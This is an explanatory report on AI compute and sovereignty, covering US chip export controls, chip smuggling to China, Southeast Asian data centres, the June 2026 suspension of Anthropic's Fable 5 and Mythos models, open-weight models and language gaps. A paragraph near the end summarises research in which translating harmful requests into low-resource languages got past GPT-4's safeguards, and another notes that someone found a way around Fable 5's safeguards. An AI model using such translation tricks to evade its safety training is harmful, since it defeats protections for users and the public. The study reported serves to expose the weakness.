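The two cases differ less when the data centres serve Chinese customers. Each site has 15.8 million TPP, so either company could rent out about three-quarters of its chips to Chinese firms without crossing the threshold. If the supplier knows that they will rent out more, it needs a licence for both, except where the chips are for commercial recommender systems. Splitting the chips between two linked data centres would not avoid this requirement, because the rule counts linked sites together. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived.

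Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

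### What the controls have done to China

Huawei's output is the best guide to how far China can replace the chips it can't buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

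Huawei's main bottleneck in making AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and feeds data to the chip. The United States has controlled exports of this memory since December 2024, and Huawei is using up the foreign supplies it stockpiled. If it has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner in Taiwan can.

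Huawei trails Nvidia by less in computing per dollar than in computing per chip. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's best chip costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At that price, Nvidia's chip would provide about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. Huawei also links more chips into one system, though its software is less mature.

These estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia. They don't show what Huawei would have made without the controls, and Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia anyway. Beijing also caused some of China's shortage by restricting the H20 when Washington was willing to allow its sale.

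Smuggling has offset part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute and three times the compute of all legally imported H20s. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate combines two methods, one based on court cases and press investigations of missing chips, the other on the size of the resale market in China. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest depends on what share of smuggling becomes public, which could be from 10% to 80%.

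An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both build on a Center for a New American Security study of smuggling in 2024, but they suggest that smuggling is extensive and that the controls still restrict supply considerably. Smuggled chips also cost more. In the two cases where Epoch AI lists both the resale price and the manufacturer's price, the chips resold for about 1.3 and 2.1 times what the manufacturer charged.

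US export controls have affected Chinese AI models less than they have affected chips. China has far less AI compute than the United States, yet its best open-weight models are only months behind. Renting computing power abroad may explain some of this, and the November rule is the first serious attempt to cut off that access.

### Southeast Asia and Brazil

The earlier controls probably helped Malaysia's data centre industry. Chinese companies that could not import the chips reportedly leased computing power in Southeast Asia instead (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Part of the region's appeal was its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing (Wen 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity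 in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

The industry has since become a large part of the economy. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. The total since 2021 is nearly US$100 billion, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). These figures predate the November rule, so they show how much Malaysia has at stake but do not measure any losses from it. Approved projects can also fall through for reasons unrelated to the rule.

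All claims about losses so far are forecasts. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and he added that operators often reserve more electricity than they are sure to need in order to fix the price, so some of that capacity might never have opened, whatever the rules were. A property consultant in the same article was less worried, saying that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers would struggle most to find funding.

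The governments have responded cautiously. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have gone to China, and six related firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia told its data centres not to serve the seven firms and promised that nobody would use the country to get round export controls. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) reports that Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and began talks with Washington about the details, Thailand promised closer checks on data centres, and Indonesia asked its industry what the rule would cost. Ang reports no response from Brazil.

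None of the four Southeast Asian governments has threatened to switch to Chinese chips, though they have had only a few weeks to react. The threat would be weak anyway, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers want the ones it does make. Governments that fear dependence would see the four governments' compliance as evidence for their view.

### Do the controls cause the divide?

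Most countries lacked advanced chips even before US controls reached them, so the controls are unlikely to be the main cause of the divide. In the Compute North census of October 2023, most countries had no AI chips in the public cloud, and others, such as Brazil and Thailand, had only V100s although no US rule barred them from buying better ones. The Diffusion Rule can't explain what happened later either, since nobody enforced it. Early demand in the United States and economies of scale fit the timing much better. The controls explain much of China's shortage, and they may have slowed the Gulf states, whose suppliers needed a licence for each shipment after 2023.

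The controls could still make the gap harder to close. American companies already run many of the AI data centres outside the United States, and in five countries they can now add chips without the licence that local rivals need. Large companies can also afford lawyers to deal with the rules. Over time, the five countries might host just as many chips but own fewer of them. This is an inference from how the rule works, and any effect may take years to appear in the data.

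Good measurements of how much licensing delays deliveries, raises prices or reduces investment in third countries are hard to find. Nvidia more than doubled its quarterly revenue in the year to October 2026, so the controls have not left it short of customers. But total sales don't show whether buyers in Indonesia wait longer for chips than buyers in the United States.

The US government replies that diversion justifies the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips ending up elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). There is public evidence of diversion through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent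 with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs mismatches can have innocent causes, but this one fits the court cases. There is much less public evidence against Brazil. None of the seven blacklisted firms is there, though Patel had named it as a place where Chinese companies could get access to chips.

The risk of chips being diverted is a better argument for requiring licences than for exempting American buyers from them. In the largest smuggling case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, although Supermicro was the seller and the exemption is for buyers. A defender of the exemption could add that American courts can punish a US parent company if its chips go missing in Johor, Malaysia, but have less power over a Malaysian owner. That concern applies far less to Japanese or French owners, because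 their governments are allies that Washington trusted with almost unlimited chips in the Diffusion Rule.

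## Whether countries can rely on AI that others build

A country that doesn't want to rent AI from foreign companies needs its own computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to test whether cheap electricity would let poorer countries afford it. In the model, each country produces computing from hardware, electricity and data centre facilities, up to the limit of its capacity. Foreign buyers compare prices after adding an amount for delay, which makes computing from distant servers less valuable, and a "sovereignty premium" if they distrust the seller's country.

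Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of computing, and chips have a global price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Higher financing costs alone can cancel out this advantage. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a rich-country hyperscaler, each GPU-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the top 20 producers. Distrust among rich-country buyers then removes nearly all of the developing countries' export potential. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have middling costs but attract far more foreign investment.

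These results are about exports. A government that runs AI for its own hospitals has no foreign buyers to convince, so it avoids the sovereignty premium, but it still pays the global price for chips and the local price for capital. A $4 billion project in Armenia, with 50,000 GPUs, will soon test the results for exports. If it attracts foreign customers, trust may matter less than Lokshin assumes.

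Training a frontier model is much harder than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of training one multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so a country that could just afford it this year would need at least twice the money next year. They think many states could run models on their own terms, but very few could train them at the leaders' pace.

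National clusters also use local water and power. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the United Arab Emirates uses 34.3 million litres of water a year. That is about 14 Olympic swimming pools, which is little for a country but matters more in one where water is so scarce.

### How secure rented access is

Renting AI is cheaper than building it for nearly everyone, as long as the service keeps running. Before 2026, the best-known restrictions by country targeted China. OpenAI blocked developers there from its models in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. In June 2026, US allies lost access too.

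Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5, was also restricted, while Fable 5 was a similar model for the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

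| Date in 2026 | Restricted Mythos models | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get the Preview | Not yet released |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 goes off; some early users keep the Preview | Off worldwide |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for approved US institutions | Still off |
| 1 July | Foreign partners still have no date | Back worldwide |
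| 6 October | Security teams can apply for three levels of access | Available |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave no details of their concern in writing. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government had published no criteria that anyone could use to check either side's position.

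This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that it also stretched the law, because using American software from abroad had not generally counted as an export. Companies that had built the models into their work lost access without notice and usually had no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

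The June order shows that even close allies can be cut off. It doesn't show coercion, because Washington demanded nothing from the countries affected. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, and Anthropic's other models kept running throughout. A business that needed a good model could switch to an older one, but a security team that needed the best model for finding bugs had fewer choices.

The US government may restrict access to advanced AI models again. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A June executive order set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

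Woodward and Rogoyski compare relying on foreign AI to relying on another country's satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. The comparison explains why allies look for alternatives, but a navigation system remains useful for decades, while a country that built its own frontier model would fall behind within a year or two unless it kept paying for new ones.

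### Who received Mythos

The first 11 partners that Anthropic named for its Mythos model were all American, and the Miami Herald reported in April that Britain was the only other country with access. The British government's AI Security Institute could test the model, but British banks still could not use it six weeks after the Bank of England first raised the matter, according to Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access*.

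Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion. Citing the Financial Times, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists 14: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight in western Europe. India is the only one from the Global South, and none are in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic gave the total as more than 15.

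In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A Kenyan bank that uses Microsoft or Cisco products benefits when those companies fix them, even if no one in Kenya has the model. Starting with large suppliers therefore makes sense, but it does much less for a bank or power company whose own software was written locally and has never been checked with such a model.

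Access depended more on nationality after the US order. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept access to Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. ENISA had negotiated for weeks to get access. Australian security agencies had received access only about two weeks before the order, and in July Australia regained Fable 5 but not Mythos (Information Age, *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*).

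Since October, security teams have been able to apply for advanced capabilities through a wider programme, so the worst of the gap may have closed. But companies could decide to keep their best models to themselves. When Anthropic announced the Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had no plans to release the model generally. If companies stopped sharing such models even with selected partners, American customers would lose access too, and other countries could not secure it through supply contracts or friendly governments, because the models would not be for sale.

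### Open-weight models as insurance

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a country that has already downloaded it and has the hardware to run it. How good a substitute it makes depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading closed models on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

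| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of a browser component, out of 41 known flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these models would be less capable for ordinary customers than the scores suggest. Even so, a country that relied on Kimi K3 to search its own systems for flaws would probably miss some that an attacker with a closed model could exploit. Being a few months behind matters far less for summarising documents or answering citizens' questions.

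Hardware is the larger obstacle for poor countries. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes 35 of them. The V100s in Compute South countries hold at most 32 gigabytes, so it would take 88 of those, and the model would run slowly. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed. A government or a large university could manage that, but most small firms would have to rent the machines, often from the same foreign cloud companies. Smaller open models run on a single chip or even a laptop, and they may be enough for what the World Bank calls "small AI".

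The supply of new open models is less certain. The Chinese government could restrict future releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Open weights protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, because it can keep running the models it has already downloaded, but they protect it poorly if the cut-off lasts long enough for those models to become outdated.

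### Products sold as sovereign

American companies now sell governments AI products and services meant to reduce their dependence on American companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", which are ready-made AI data centres, in 25 countries. Such sales reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships.

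The cloud companies sell three levels of separation. At the most basic level, the American company still runs the cloud but keeps data in the customer's country and can let the customer hold the encryption keys. At the next level, a local company runs the service on American technology. S3NS, which the French group Thales controls, does this with Google's cloud. At the highest level, the system runs inside the customer's own buildings, cut off from the provider's network and sometimes from the internet.

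Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often shift dependence instead of removing it. The products give customers more control over data, and some give local developers their first access to GPUs. But switching from Nvidia to another chipmaker means rewriting a lot of code, and OpenAI's partners can't inspect or change its models. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could apply to them.

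Under the June order, encryption keys and a local operator would have protected a customer's data, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order covered any foreign user anywhere. A standalone system with an open-weight model would have kept running. Expanding it would still require American chips, however, and buyers outside the United States may have to wait for an export licence. US controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer in this way.

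A supplier can also change its plans. OpenAI shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain, which the British government had counted on for its sovereign AI ambitions.

Malaysia spreads its risk by hosting both Amazon and Alibaba. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) argues that this gives Malaysia an alternative if either the United States or China threatens to cut access, but exposes data in Malaysia to both countries' laws. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would instead keep foreign providers out of sensitive work and accept higher costs. Few developing countries have a large enough market to do the same.

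### Languages that AI handles badly

Reliable access helps less if the model works badly in the user's language. A language model learns from text, and it has far more English to learn from than Yoruba or Quechua. A smaller body of text contains fewer examples of grammar, local facts and ways of reasoning in the language, and much of it may be poor machine translation. Developers also have fewer speakers to check the model's answers.

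*IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested models on questions in logic, mathematics and general knowledge that people had translated into 17 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. Models scored well below their results in English. No foreign government can withdraw open models, but the best of them reached less than two-thirds of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o in these languages. Models have improved greatly since.

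Language also affects price. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and providers charge for each one. Developers choose the pieces from sample text, so a common English word usually gets a single token, while a word in a rarer script may break into many. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for a sample sentence. The old system needed 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. At the same price per token, a text that cost $10 to process in English would have cost about $54 in Gujarati. The new system needed 24 and 33 tokens, so at that price the text would cost about $9 in English and $12 in Gujarati. One sentence is a rough measure, but the change was large, and it came from a design choice that an American company made and Gujarati-speaking users could not have made themselves.

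Safeguards can also be weaker in languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into such languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of them got a harmful answer 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. That result is old and concerns one model, but developers have to correct its cause, safety training mostly in major languages, with every new model.

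### Data and the people who label it

Critics of AI companies complain that poor countries' data is missing from training, and also that companies take it without giving enough back. Both can be true, because a company may collect little of a country's written language and still rely on its workers. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers in Nairobi earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, an American outsourcing firm, $12.50 an hour, and the workers got no share in the product.

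Refusing to share data also has a drawback, because more data from a country would improve the models its people use. Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data in return for access and better support for the language, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The arrangement makes the product more useful to Icelanders but leaves it under OpenAI's control.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the data. It asked the community to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech, MIT Technology Review reported in 2022. The broadcaster set its own terms for anyone else who wanted to use the recordings. Speech recognition takes far less data and computing than a general-purpose model, so the project is a better precedent for small, specialized systems than for a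 national equivalent of ChatGPT.

### Who uses AI

Countries can use frontier models heavily without building them. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI, compared with 28% in the United States. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, South Korea, Australia and Singapore also used its Claude models more per person than the United States did. All of these are rich countries with good internet access. Microsoft put use at 14% across the Global South, compared with 25% in the Global North.

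Income and internet access explain much of that gap, but language seems to matter separately. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a regression to account for economic and demographic differences between countries. The share of people using AI was still about 20% lower than expected in countries where low-resource languages dominate. Such a country would have about 12% of its people using AI if a similar country with a well-supported language had 15%.

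The estimate comes from a company that sells AI, and the effect of language may partly reflect factors the regression omits, such as the number of office jobs. Still, the effect is plausible, and Microsoft credits some of South Korea's recent rise in AI use to improvements in models' Korean.

The adoption figures support the World Bank's view that a country can benefit from AI it didn't build, and that electricity, connectivity and skills come first. They also show that this view is incomplete, because a government can lay cables and train teachers but has little control over how well a foreign model works in the local language. That depends mainly on the company that builds the model, which has little commercial reason to spend money on a small, poor market. The cheapest way for such a country to fix this itself is to adapt an open-weight model with local data.
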